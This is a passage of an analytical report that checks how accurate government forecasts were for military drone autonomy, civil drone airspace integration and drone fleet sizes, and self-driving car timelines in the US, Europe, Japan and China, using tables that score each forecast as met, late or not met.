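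Some officials had seen that cost was part of the trouble. In the 2013 edition, George Solhan of the Office of Naval Research said that the Navy could not support small teams of Marines with robots whose sensors cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and whose software cost millions. He was talking about ground robots, but the same problem applies to anything an army expects to lose in large numbers.

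### How far the dates moved

The table shows the periods that planners attached to swarms and to uncrewed air combat.

| Capability | Document | Period attached |
|---|---|---|
| Swarms | Roadmaps of 2001, 2002 and 2005 | Top of a scale on a chart ending in 2025 |
| Swarms | Navy plan, before mid-2005 | After 2015 |
| Swarms | Air Force Flight Plan, 2009 | By 2047 |
| Swarms | 2011 roadmap | A challenge for 2011-36 |
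| Swarms ("smart teams") | 2013 roadmap | Beyond 2020 |
| Swarms of mixed drones | 2018 roadmap | "Far-term", in a plan ending in 2042 |
| Air combat | 2005 roadmap | 2020-25 |
| Air combat | Air Force Flight Plan, 2009 | "Soon" |
| Air combat (wingmen) | 2011 roadmap | On a chart running from 2011 to "2025+" |
| Air combat (wingmen) | 2013 roadmap | Beyond 2020 |
| Wingmen | 2018 roadmap | "Mid-term", in a plan ending in 2042 |

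The latest date for swarms slipped 17 years, from 2025 in the 2001 edition to 2042 in the 2018 edition. That is an average of one year per calendar year, or about 2.4 years for each of the seven editions after the first.

For air combat, the size of the slip depends on what "mid-term" means. If the near, middle and far terms each cover a third of the plan's 25 years, the mid-term ends around the start of 2034. On that reading, the closing date moved by about eight years between 2005 and 2018, or roughly 1.6 years for each of the five new editions. The real slip is larger, because a wingman is an easier goal than the replacement fighter in the 2005 chart.

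The format explains part of the swarm figure. Each edition covers about 25 years, so the date for anything in the last period gets a year later with each year that passes. But the planners chose to keep swarms in that period each time, and by 2018 this was probably too cautious. Their far-term example that year was a group of different drones that scouts and strikes in support of ground soldiers, and Ukrainian soldiers had a small version of that seven years later.

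### Drones that choose their own targets

The 2011 roadmap stated that people would keep the decision to use lethal force, and the choice of each target, "for the foreseeable future". All armed US drones were at level 1 for such decisions. As an exception, the roadmap acknowledged that the United States had for decades run defensive weapons on ships and at bases that could respond automatically to an incoming attack while a person supervised.

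The Pentagon turned this practice into policy in November 2012 with Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines autonomous weapons as those that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. It does not forbid them, but most new ones must pass a review by senior officials before development and again before fielding. The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023 with the same central requirement.

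Weapons that find their own targets existed before the policy. The 2013 planners described Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives at enemy radars when they switch on, and noted that China, India, South Korea and Turkey had bought it. Radars are easy targets to recognise because they emit a signal. The planners also described an American design, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which would work in swarms to hunt moving vehicles. Its developers had recently added a human controller who could redirect it or call off an attack.

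Vehicles are much harder to recognise than radars. In 2011 the planners wrote that no machine could yet understand a complex setting and judge the intentions of others in it. They hoped for progress from fields such as "neuro-fuzzy systems", which combine neural networks with rules that allow for degrees of truth. The breakthrough came from deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from many examples. Deep learning began to win image-recognition contests in 2012, and the planners could not reasonably have predicted when this would happen. By 2018 they were describing it as a promising way to learn patterns from data.

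For most of the period, policy was a secondary obstacle, because the machines could not have done the job even if the directive had allowed it. Many Ukrainian drones now carry a small computer that locks on to a target the pilot has picked out on the video, then steers the last few hundred metres by itself, because Russian jamming cuts the pilot's link as the drone descends. A person still chooses the target, but the machine already recognises and follows it, so letting it choose the target as well depends more on permission and error rates than on basic ability.

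The 2018 roadmap stated that the Pentagon had no weapon that could search for, identify, select and attack targets without an operator's input. It also mentioned the talks in Geneva about a treaty on such weapons, and warned that a ban would severely limit what the United States could develop. The warning suggests that the planners expected law to be the binding constraint.

The directive allows a wingman that flies itself, carries extra missiles and fires when a pilot tells it to, so it does not explain why wingmen came late. The delay came from funding and engineering problems, wars that called for other aircraft, and reluctance inside the Air Force. A 2009 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine suggested that the hardest task might be getting airmen to accept drones as the equals of piloted aircraft. It quoted a cadet candidate who had visited the Air Force Academy and said the cadets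 there were excited about fighters and resigned to drones.

### Testing and trust

The planners correctly expected early on that the hard part of autonomy would be showing that a system could be relied on. In 2010, *Technology Horizons* called certifiable trust in autonomous systems the main technical barrier, and the 2011 joint edition explained why.

Engineers verify that an aircraft's software meets its specification and validate that it does the job it is for. Both checks work best when testers can list the situations that the software will meet. An autonomous system is supposed to cope with situations that nobody has listed, and one that learns may behave differently after the test than during it. The planners warned that software built for expected problems may "fail badly" on others, a warning the Defense Science Board would repeat in 2012. The planners' example was a volcanic ash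 cloud, which an aircraft must avoid even though no one can reliably predict it when an eruption begins.

They concluded that unless the Pentagon found new ways of testing, it would face either extreme growth in costs or limits on what it could field. They wanted "red teams" to provoke the full range of a system's behaviour in realistic conditions. They also wanted safeguards for the cases that testing would miss, since no process could guarantee error-free software.

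Progress after that was slow. A separate roadmap for testing unmanned systems, presented through INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, laid out a move from remote control to autonomy and from single vehicles to teams, in increasingly complex missions and surroundings. In 2013 the Department of Defense admitted that although Navy and Pentagon leaders had made autonomy a high priority, nobody had identified "specific pathways" for introducing it. In 2018 the planners called lack of trust, among soldiers and the public, "a major roadblock".

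Certifying autonomous software is a real obstacle for aircraft that are expensive, carry heavy weapons or fly over friendly people. When software flew the X-62A in dogfights, the Air Force kept safety pilots aboard. Certification matters less for the drones used in Ukraine that cost a few hundred dollars. They can fail often and still be worth launching, and their makers learn more from using them at the front than from a long certification process. The 2013 planners came close to this point when they wrote that the loss of an unmanned system is to some extent acceptable if it saves lives. They did not ask whether cheap, expendable machines might need a lighter standard of proof, and so might become autonomous first.

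The first ten years end in 2014 or 2015 for the Navy's plan, 2019 for the Flight Plan, 2020 for the Army's roadmap, 2021 for the 2011 edition and 2023 for the edition released in December 2013.

| Statement | Forecast date | Event that counts | Tenth year | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy has one control system for land, sea and air (plan) | 2012 | None found | Not met | Not met |
| Navy deploys mixed autonomous swarms (plan) | After 2015 | No closing date | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
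| Medium-sized drones suppress air defences | 2019 | None found | Not met | Not met |
| Air Force fields a replacement for the Reaper | 2020 | None found | Cannot be scored | Not met |
| Optionally piloted aircraft "emerge" in the Army | 2016-25 | Black Hawk flight with nobody aboard, 2022 | Cannot be scored | Met |
| Apache crews direct drones in flight | 2012 | First unit ready, November 2013 | Late | Late |
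| One operator "could" manage several Air Force drones in transit | 2017-22 | None found in routine use | Not met | Not met |
| Loyal wingmen and "smart teams" | Beyond 2020 | No closing date | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
| People keep the decision to use lethal force | "Foreseeable future" | No date given | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |

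## Civil drones: US and European plans to open the airspace

Civil regulators can tolerate far fewer failures than an army flying cheap drones at the front, because a delivery drone flies over people's homes and may meet a light aircraft. Routine civil use therefore needed legal permission as well as technology, and authorities in the United States and Europe set dates for both.

### Why the airspace was hard to share

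Pilots avoid collisions partly by looking out of the window, which aviation rules call "see and avoid". A drone's pilot sits on the ground and can't do this once the drone is out of sight. The drone then needs sensors to find other aircraft and software to steer it clear of them, which is called "sense and avoid" or "detect and avoid". This is fairly easy if the other aircraft broadcasts its position by radio. Many gliders and older light aeroplanes don't, so the drone has to spot them with a camera or radar that is light enough to carry.

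The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation and runs air traffic control, described further obstacles in its 2013 roadmap, *Integration of Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) in the National Airspace System*. A drone depends on a data link that may fail or be jammed. It can't follow a controller's instruction to keep another aircraft in view. Existing rules also assumed a pilot on board. They covered the security of cockpit doors, for example, but a drone's "cockpit" might be an office, a vehicle or a patch of open ground.

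The FAA therefore approved civil drones one case at a time. By August 2012 it had issued 114 special certificates, covering 16 models of drone and six of optionally piloted aircraft. It normally issued them for research, crew training or market surveys, so they were of little use to companies with paying customers.

### The dates that governments set

Congress wanted faster progress. U.S. Congress' *H. R. 658*, which became law in February 2012, required a plan for the "safe integration" of civil drones by 30 September 2015. Several earlier deadlines led up to that date:

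- The FAA had until August 2012 to set up a programme at six test ranges.
- It had until February 2013 to publish a five-year roadmap, which it then had to update every year.
- A final rule for drones under 55 pounds was due 18 months after the plan went to Congress, which meant August 2014 if the plan was on time.

The FAA's roadmap, published nine months late in November 2013, defined integration, which the law had not done. It used "integration" for routine flight under general rules and "accommodation" for case-by-case permission with special precautions. When the roadmap came out, the FAA was still evaluating applications to run the test ranges.

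The roadmap also showed that the FAA did not expect to meet the 2015 date in full. The agency called sense-and-avoid technology "immature" and considered a certified system on board the drone necessary for full integration. It thought such systems might not be feasible until the "long-term", defined as 2022 to 2026. On this schedule, published two years before the deadline, full integration would be about seven years late or more. The FAA also described its target dates as "not commitments", and on a single page it expected to propose the small-drone rule both in 2013 and in early 2014.

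The European plan was more gradual. The European Commission had set up a group of regulators, research bodies and industry associations in July 2012, and the group presented its plan at the Paris Air Show the following June. The European RPAS Steering Group's *Roadmap for the integration of civil Remotely-Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2013) divided the work into periods:

| Period | What the group expected |
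|---|---|
| 2013 | Light drones fly within sight in some countries, under national rules |
| 2014-18 | Such flights happen daily, and common rules "might be expected" towards the end |
| 2019-23 | Drones fly on instruments in almost all classes of airspace, and flights beyond sight expand |
| 2024-28 | Drones share most airspace with crewed aircraft and cross borders after filing a flight plan |

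The Commission did not adopt these dates. The group wrote that a delay in one activity would shift the dates but not the order of the steps, so the order was the firmer part of the forecast. In December 2013, EU leaders called for progressive integration from 2016, according to the European Commission (2014).

Neither plan was meant to bring autonomous aircraft into shared airspace. The European group left fully autonomous drones out of its scope. The FAA assumed one pilot for each drone and wrote that "Autonomous operations are not permitted", meaning operations of any drone whose design prevents a person from intervening in normal flight.

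### What the rules allowed, and when

The FAA finalised its small-drone rule, Part 107, in 2016, about two years after the date set by law. The rule let operators make ordinary flights without individual permission, provided they kept the drone in sight. In 2021 the FAA amended it to allow some flights over people and at night, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens.

The FAA had not integrated other civil drones into the airspace by September 2015, and it still has not. An operator who wants to fly a commercial drone of more than 55 pounds still needs an individual exemption. The agency continues to run trials at airports. *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) reported a new programme in August to examine drone flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders. The previous programme ended in 2025 after identifying more challenges.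 The annual updates to the roadmap also lapsed, and the third edition, *Integration of Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) in the National Airspace System* (2020), came seven years after the first.

In Europe, national authorities regulated drones under 150 kilograms, while the EU's aviation agency regulated heavier ones. The steering group wanted to transfer responsibility for the lighter drones to the EU around 2016. An EU law did this in 2018, and common rules that sort flights by risk took effect at the end of 2020. The safest flights need no prior authorisation, riskier ones need approval based on a risk assessment, and the riskiest face requirements close to those for crewed aircraft.

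The common rules were therefore two years late. Daily flights within the pilot's sight came on time, but they were easy to forecast because several countries already allowed them in 2013. The step planned for 2019 to 2023, routine instrument flight by civil drones among airliners, has not happened, and the final step depends on it. The forecast order of events has been more accurate than the forecast dates.

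### Flight beyond the operator's sight

Under the 2016 US rule, most commercial drones still need a waiver to fly out of sight. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why this matters after a disaster, when the area to be inspected may stretch for dozens of miles. Without a waiver, the operator has to post a chain of observers along the route.

The FAA began work on a rule for drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) more than four years before it proposed one, according to FLYING Magazine's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. A 2024 law gave the agency four months to publish a proposal and another 16 months to finish the rule. The proposal, known as Part 108, appeared on 7 August 2025, almost 11 months late. President Trump had ordered a final rule by 1 February 2026, but the FAA missed that deadline too (DroneXL, 2026).

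The legal deadline for the final rule is 7 December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported four days before the deadline that the White House was still reviewing the rule, which it had received on 10 July. Industry officials expect the rule to be only the start of flying at commercial scale, according to Aviation Week's *Waypoint*.

### Forecasts of the fleet

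In about 2011, the FAA also forecast that Americans would own 25,000 small drones by 2020 and 30,000 by 2030, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Revises UAS Forecast Upward Significantly*. The often-quoted forecast of 30,000 by 2020 seems to combine these two figures. The 2012 edition predicted roughly 10,000 active commercial drones in five years (Schoffstall 2013).

Forecasts rose sharply in 2016. The FAA, working with the market analysis firm Teal Group, expected the fleet to grow from 32,800 drones that year to 542,500 by 2020 (Aviation Today, 2016). In the same forecast, it expected sales of 7 million drones in 2020, including 2.7 million for commercial use (HeliHub, 2016). These figures are hard to reconcile, because the FAA estimated commercial sales of 600,000 in 2016, 18 times the fleet it gave for that year.

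Forecasters had no register to check against until owners had to register hobby drones from December 2015 and commercial ones from April 2016. The next editions of the FAA forecast could start from real counts. The 2017 edition forecast growth from 42,000 commercial drones to about 442,000 by 2021, according to UAS Vision's *FAA Forecasts Growth of Commercial and Hobbyist UAS*. The engineering magazine ENR gave the forecast's low and high cases as 238,000 and 1.6 million. The 2018 edition put the number at 110,604 in 2017 and forecast 451,800 by 2022, according to the legal site JD Supra.

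Scoring these forecasts requires deciding which drones to count. Commercial registrations expire after three years unless renewed, so the count can include every commercial drone ever registered or only those with valid registrations. The FAA's 2026 forecast gives 1,074,451 ever registered and 424,516 with valid registrations at the end of 2025. Subtracting the monthly growth it reports for 2023 to 2025 leaves about 688,000 and 318,000 at the end of 2022.

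The totals for 2020 and 2021 are estimates. Owners registered more than 175,000 drones in 2018, according to AVweb's *FAA 20-Year Forecast*, which brings the number ever registered to about 286,000 by the end of that year. The estimates assume that this total then rose at a steady pace to 688,000 in 2022. The estimates of valid registrations include only drones registered in the previous three years. The same method gives 302,000 valid registrations for 2022, close to the 318,000 above.

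| Edition | Forecast | Ever registered | Forecast divided by outcome | Valid registrations | Forecast divided by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2011 | 25,000 by 2020 | 487,000 | 0.05 | 376,000 | 0.07 |
| 2012 | 10,000 by 2017 | 110,604 | 0.09 | 110,604 | 0.09 |
| 2016 | 542,500 by 2020 | 487,000 | 1.1 | 376,000 | 1.4 |
| 2017 | 442,000 by 2021 | 587,000 | 0.75 | 302,000 | 1.5 |
| 2018 | 451,800 by 2022 | 688,000 | 0.66 | 318,000 | 1.4 |

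The forecasts in the first two editions were too low by a factor of ten or more. The forecasters were guessing at the size of a market that was not yet legal, and they based the 2012 figure on the rules they expected. They also did not foresee how cheap small camera drones would become.

From 2016 the forecasts were much closer, but whether they were too high or too low depends on which registrations are counted. The 2018 edition was a third too low if all registrations are counted and about 40 percent too high if only valid ones are. It forecast that the commercial fleet would grow by 44 percent in the first year, but the fleet grew by 170 percent. Many owners later let their registrations lapse.

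The FAA has since switched its main forecast to valid registrations, which are closer to the usual meaning of "fleet" but still a rough measure. The agency thinks the true active fleet could be much larger, but only 65.5 percent of commercial operators in its 2025 survey had made at least one non-recreational flight. Using registrations, it forecasts 540,845 commercial drones in 2030, almost exactly the number the 2016 edition forecast for 2020.

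The 2016 sales forecast was probably the least accurate of the forecasts that were too high. It predicted sales of 2.7 million commercial drones a year, but owners registered only about 100,000 a year around 2020. Some buyers don't register their drones, but unregistered drones would have to outnumber registered ones by 26 to one to account for the gap.

Forecasts for hobby drones were also too high. The 2017 edition forecast 3.5 million by 2021, but the FAA's upper estimate for 2025 is 1.93 million, which assumes that everyone who registered is still flying. Its lower estimate is 0.41 million, so the size of the current hobby fleet is uncertain by more than a factor of four.

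### Was it caution or technology?

The FAA missed dates that it partly controlled. In *FAA's Progress and Challenges in Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, the Transportation Department's assistant inspector general told Congress about both technological and regulatory barriers. The importance of these barriers varied by type of flight.

Flying small drones within the pilot's sight needed hardly any new technology, because the pilot can see both the drone and any approaching aircraft. The Czech Republic, France, Ireland, Italy, Sweden, Switzerland and the UK all had national drone rules by June 2013, three years before the United States. The American delay was therefore mostly a matter of procedure and caution. The FAA had warned that an average rule takes several years and that drone rules might take longer, since it must publish a proposal, consider comments and avoid unnecessary burdens.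 Congress complicated the job by barring the FAA from writing new rules for hobbyists' model aircraft, even though a hobbyist and a surveyor might fly the same machine.

The technology for flying drones beyond the pilot's sight was not ready in 2013, but regulators also chose a demanding version of the problem. The FAA wanted to avoid harming existing operators, and the European group wanted "no additional mandatory equipment" for other airspace users. A drone would therefore have to detect by itself every glider that did not broadcast its position. If all aircraft broadcast their positions, a simple receiver would handle much of the detection.

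The 2025 proposal shifts some of this burden to crewed aircraft. Those that don't broadcast their position would have to give way to drones in some circumstances. This would not apply when they are using airports or heliports, in the busiest controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. DroneXL blames this provision for the missed February deadline. The FAA reopened public comments on it in January, and the business aviation association NBAA (2025) later asked for a group of experts to look at the options. Even if engineers make the equipment cheaper, someone still has to decide which aircraft must carry it and which must give way.

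Some caution is reasonable, because a collision with a passenger aircraft would do far more damage than a late rule. Ryan reported that GAO auditors found gaps in the FAA's plans for communication and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The FAA also depends on industry bodies for technical standards and on the White House for approval. Immature technology is enough to explain why full integration failed in 2015, but the delays of the past few years probably have more to do with procedure and the dispute over right of way.

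### How autonomous today's flights are

A typical inspection drone in the United States is automated or remotely piloted. Software holds it steady and may fly a planned path along a roof or bridge, while a pilot nearby watches and can take over. Commercial operators with one or two registered drones reported an average of 69 working flights in 2025, lasting about 24 minutes each.

Longer inspections rely on special permission. Southern Company, an electricity utility, flies drones beyond their operators' sight to help check 29,000 miles of power lines. NBAA describes this as "paving the way for true remote autonomous operations", which suggests the company has not yet achieved them.

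Delivery drones have gone further. Companies such as Zipline and Wing, owned by Google's parent company, let software fly the whole trip from take-off to return. A remote operator typically supervises several aircraft and can order one to turn back or land. This departs from the FAA's 2013 assumption of one pilot per drone but meets its requirement that a person can intervene. These flights are level 3, human supervised, on the Pentagon's 2011 scale. The software plans little beyond the route, and a customer's order sets the destination. The training company Pilot Institute describes the proposed rule as focused on autonomous flight with minimal human supervision, so this kind of flying would expand if the rule takes effect.

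In the table, the ten-year period ends in 2021 for the oldest fleet forecast, 2022 for the law and the 2012 fleet forecast, 2023 for the two roadmaps, and 2026 for the 2016 forecasts. Fleet sizes are counts of valid registrations.

| Statement | Forecast date | Event that counts | Tenth year | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil drones integrated into US airspace (goal) | 2015 | Routine flight only for small drones within sight | Not met | Not met |
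| Final US rule for small drones (goal) | 2014 | Part 107, 2016 | Late | Late |
| Final US rule for wider integration (goal) | 2015 | Part 108 still under review | Not met | Not met |
| Light drones fly daily within sight in Europe | 2018 | Routine flights under national rules | Met | Met |
| Common European rules "might be expected" | 2018 | Rules in force, end of 2020 | Late | Late |
| Drones fly on instruments in almost all European airspace classes | 2023 | None found | Not met | Not met |
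| Drones share most European airspace | 2028 | Window still open | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
| 25,000 small drones in the US | 2020 | About 376,000 | Met | Met |
| 10,000 commercial drones in the US | 2017 | 110,604 | Met | Met |
| 542,500 commercial drones in the US | 2020 | 424,516 at the end of 2025 | Not met | Not met |
| 7 million drones sold a year in the US | 2020 | No official count of sales | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |

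## Self-driving cars in government transport plans

Between 2013 and 2016, transport ministries and their advisory bodies published dates for the arrival of self-driving cars. The cars arrived, in some cities years before those dates, but as company-run taxis in mapped areas, whereas most of the plans were about privately owned cars.

### The levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering association, divides driving automation into six levels, which ERTRAC's *Automated Driving Roadmap* (2015) adopted for Europe:

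- Level 0: the driver does everything, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency.
- Level 1: the car either steers or controls its speed.
- Level 2: the car does both, and the driver watches the road all the time.
- Level 3: the car drives itself in some conditions, such as a motorway jam. The driver may look away but has to take over when the car asks.
- Level 4: the car drives itself within set areas and conditions, and needs no driver there.
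- Level 5: the car drives itself anywhere that a person could.

The levels differ in who has to watch the road, so an observer can check which level a car meets. Nobody could do this with the Pentagon's ten-step scale for drones. Level 4 is the test case here because it is the lowest level at which a car can drive with nobody at the wheel.

Other governments used cruder scales. The *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles*, issued in 2013 by the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), defined five levels of automation. The highest was a car that handles an entire trip. Japan's planners based their own levels on NHTSA's. On both scales, a taxi confined to one city and a car that can go anywhere share the top level, so planners had to give a single date for both.

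*The Pathway to Driverless Cars* (2015), from Britain's Department for Transport, defined two categories of automated car. A "highly automated" car still needs a driver on board, and a "fully automated" one can handle all normal traffic, roads and weather. A driverless taxi that operates only within Phoenix fits neither category.

### The dates and their authors

Japan's government adopted its first public-private roadmap for intelligent transport in June 2014. The Cabinet Office's *Efforts to Secure Traffic Safety* gives the schedule alongside European target dates. A government slide from March 2015, *自動走行システムの分類と法制度の関係性について*, explains that the years were shared targets to work toward and did not bind the state or the companies. The Cabinet Office's *官民ITS構想・ロードマップ2015* kept the same years. The cabinet's IT strategy headquarters (IT総合戦略本部) revised the plan heavily in May 2016, and its *官民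 ITS構想・ロードマップ 2016* added driverless transport services in limited areas by 2020.

In Europe, industry did much of the roadmap writing. ERTRAC is an advisory council on road transport research, and its *final Automated Driving roadmap published* (2015) credits a task force of more than 80 experts from companies, research bodies and national authorities. The task force wanted the European Commission to fund research, including €20-30 million for a cross-border trial of level 3 cars. It set the roadmap's dates itself, and they did not bind any government.

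Dokic, Müller and Meyer (2015) gave the most precise European dates in *European Roadmap Smart Systems for Automated Driving*. They wrote it for EPoSS, a platform of electronics companies and research institutes, and drew on surveys of carmakers and their suppliers.

| Plan | What its authors dated | Date | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2014 | Level 3, with automatic merging | Early 2020s | Page 40 |
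| Japan, 2014 | Fully automatic driving | Late 2020s or later | Page 40 |
| Japan, 2016 | Driverless services in limited areas | 2020 | Pages 1 and 20 |
| EPoSS, 2015 | Level 3 in motorway jams | 2020 | Page 18 |
| EPoSS, 2015 | Level 3 at motorway speeds | 2022 | Page 18 |
| EPoSS, 2015 | Level 4 on motorways | 2025 at the latest | Page 18 |
| EPoSS, 2015 | Level 4 in cities | 2030 at the latest | Page 18 |
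| ERTRAC, 2015 | Highly automated vehicles on the market | 2020-25 | Page 29 |
| Britain, 2015 | Cars that drive themselves in all circumstances | Not before the 2020s | Paragraph 2.1 |

Germany's strategy of September 2015 had three headline objectives, which Pischler (2016), a transport ministry official, listed in a talk: to remain a lead provider, to become a lead market, and to put automated and connected vehicles on the roads. None of the three had a target year. The dated German forecast comes from an expert report for the economics ministry. According to Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a science news service, the report forecast that highly automated driving on the autobahn would be possible by 2020 at the latest, and that driverless vehicles would be on public roads only well after that.

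NHTSA gave no date for the arrival of self-driving cars. It thought drivers' relationship with their cars would probably change significantly in ten to twenty years, but that prediction is too vague to score. It also said it was "too soon to reach conclusions" about whether a car could drive itself safely everywhere (p. 3).

### Motorways: late, slow and rare

The plans agreed most closely about level 3 driving on motorways, which most of them expected in about 2020, slightly too early. In March 2021, Honda began leasing out 100 Legend saloons in Japan that could drive themselves in motorway jams. Mercedes-Benz won German approval in December 2021 for a similar system that worked at up to 60 km/h, and put it on sale in May 2022. BMW followed in 2024, and Mercedes raised its limit to 95 km/h in 2025.

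The next step, the "highway chauffeur" that Dokic and colleagues expected to arrive in 2022, has not come. By ERTRAC's definition, it would drive at up to 130 km/h from motorway entrance to exit, in all lanes, and overtake. No level 3 car on sale is known to do that. The United Nations rule for such systems has allowed 130 km/h and lane changes since January 2023, so regulation doesn't explain the gap.

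Weak demand partly explains the limited use of level 3 systems. Mercedes left its level 3 system out of the updated S-Class in January 2026, reportedly because few customers had paid for it. A level 3 driver may read a message but can't sleep or sit in the back, because the car may require the driver to take over within seconds. In 2013 NHTSA had already listed the risk of interrupting a driver who is busy with something else as a research question. A good level 2 system costs less and feels much the same, except that the driver must watch the road.

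Japan met its target for automated driving on expressways by redefining it. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe said in November 2015 that such driving should be possible by 2020. Six months later, the government's IT Strategic Headquarters turned this into a plan to have a "semi-automatic pilot" on the market by 2020. This was a level 2 system, which leaves the driver responsible, and was much less than Abe's statement alone would have led people to expect. Nissan began selling one in September 2019.

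### Cities: early, and in taxis

In October 2020 Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. The cars operated at level 4, with nobody in the front seats, on ordinary streets in mixed traffic.

Dokic and colleagues expected self-driving cars to reach cities last, by 2030, because they thought pedestrians, cyclists, traffic signs and roundabouts made cities far more complex than motorways. In practice cities came first, and Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, five years after its Phoenix service opened.

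Speed probably explains this. A self-driving car that can't interpret its surroundings can usually slow down and stop, but doing so is more dangerous on a motorway. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it is almost seven times as long at 130 km/h as at 50 km/h, and a car stopped in a motorway lane is a hazard to other traffic. City streets are harder to interpret, but a car can stop on them more safely.

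Waymo's troubles in 2026 fit this account. On 11 November California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its city service continued, with more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The cities include Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. Carscoops, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), reported that one of two safety recalls had no fix yet.

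Driverless cars nonetheless have a strong safety record. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. The Department for Transport made a stronger claim in 2015. It listed the errors behind most collisions, such as distraction and misjudging other road users, and wrote, "Automated vehicles will not make these mistakes." The cars do make fewer of those errors, but they also make mistakes that a person rarely would, such as driving into a closed construction zone.

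ERTRAC's task force reported in 2015 that the Chinese government expected automated driving to be a reality by 2020. In August 2022, Baidu began charging for rides with nobody aboard but the passengers in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing. By about the start of 2026, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide each had roughly a thousand robotaxis or more.

### The plans that were too cautious

The 2030 date for cities was not strictly wrong, because Dokic and colleagues wrote "at the latest", but it was a poor guide to timing. Under the 30 percent rule of Fye and colleagues, a forecast with a 15-year horizon may miss by four and a half years either way, so the event should have come no earlier than about mid-2025. It happened in Phoenix more than four years before that. A city that planned around the 2030 date would have begun writing rules for robotaxis long after the first ones were carrying passengers.

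Dokic and colleagues partly expected this. They described an evolutionary path, in which carmakers add functions to ordinary cars, and a revolutionary path, in which the technology comes from robotics. They warned that the revolutionary path might lead to fully autonomous driving "sooner than originally conceived". Waymo took that path. But Dokic and colleagues had tied their city milestone to the revolutionary path and still gave that milestone the latest date of the three.

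The forecast was about Europe, though, and the period it covers has not ended. Several European cities host trials, but none is known to have a service as large as those in Phoenix or Wuhan.

In 2014, Japan's planners set a goal of fully automatic driving in the late 2020s or later. That date looks equally cautious if driverless city taxis count, but the planners defined the top level of automation too broadly to tell whether they do. The goal also has no end year, so Japan can't miss it.

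In the United States, NHTSA was cautious in describing existing technology. On page 10 of its 2013 statement, it wrote that it knew of no level 4 system under development for wide-scale use. Google was then testing its cars on Californian roads, and an NHTSA press release classed them as level 3. That classification was fair at the time, since each car had a test driver ready to take over, but it did not account for Google's move toward cars that needed no test driver. In October 2015, a blind man rode alone through Austin in one of Google's cars.

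NHTSA revised its position soon after that. In *Autonomous Vehicles Policy Update 2016* (2016), it promised guidance for fully autonomous vehicles within six months. The guidance came out in September 2016, about two months late.

### Why fleets came before private cars

The European planners foresaw driverless fleets but expected them to be slow. ERTRAC's task force planned a separate path for cities, with small "cybercars", limited at first to 40 km/h on dedicated infrastructure, and buses in their own lanes. Privately owned cars in ordinary traffic would gain one automated function at a time. The driverless services that arrived combined the two paths, with fleet operators running ordinary cars at normal city speeds.

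The roadmap already included an example of that model. In a survey of other countries, the task force described 53 driverless trucks at Rio Tinto's iron ore mines in Western Australia, which controllers supervised from Perth, 1,800 kilometres away. The mining company chose the routes, kept the maps up to date and could intervene remotely, much as Waymo does in cities. The task force treated the trucks as a foreign curiosity and did not ask whether the same arrangement might suit passenger cars.

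Expensive sensors and computers can pay for themselves much sooner in a taxi than in a family car, because a taxi spends more time on the road. The average driver in England spends 235 hours a year at the wheel, according to the Department for Transport. A taxi that works 12 hours a day drives for 4,380 hours a year, almost 19 times as many. A taxi company can also refuse trips outside its area and keep its cars off the road in heavy snow, whereas a private owner expects to drive to any address in any weather.

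Volvo and the Swedish authorities planned a trial in which customers would use 100 self-driving cars on about 50 kilometres of road around Gothenburg. Volvo later cut the trial back, and the families who took part drove cars that still needed their attention. In May 2024 Renault announced that it would develop driverless minibuses for public transport, but that it saw little prospect of going beyond driver assistance in private cars for the time being.

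No company is known to sell a private car that drives itself at level 4 on public roads, let alone at level 5. Even if one did, such cars would take years to become common. The Japanese planners noted in 2016 that Japan had about 80 million vehicles and bought about 5 million new ones a year, so replacing them all would take more than 15 years.

The ERTRAC roadmap cites a research firm's forecast of 44 million automated vehicles worldwide by 2030 (p. 4). That looks unlikely to come true unless level 2 cars count, since robotaxi fleets number in the thousands. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that early forecasts put mass adoption in the 2020s, and projects a more gradual path.

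### Laws and services

Governments control their own laws, so their target dates for legal changes should be the easiest to meet. Germany did well at changing its laws. It convened a round table of industry, academia and officials in 2013, according to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *Automated and connected driving*. One aim of the resulting strategy was a legal framework that would let cars drive without constant monitoring, as Polis' *Germany launches its strategy for automated transport* (2015) reported. Parliament passed such a law in 2017, four years before any carmaker had a car approved to use it, and in 2021 passed another that allows level 4 vehicles in approved areas. Germany still has no driverless taxi service on the American scale, which suggests that legal permission was not the main obstacle.

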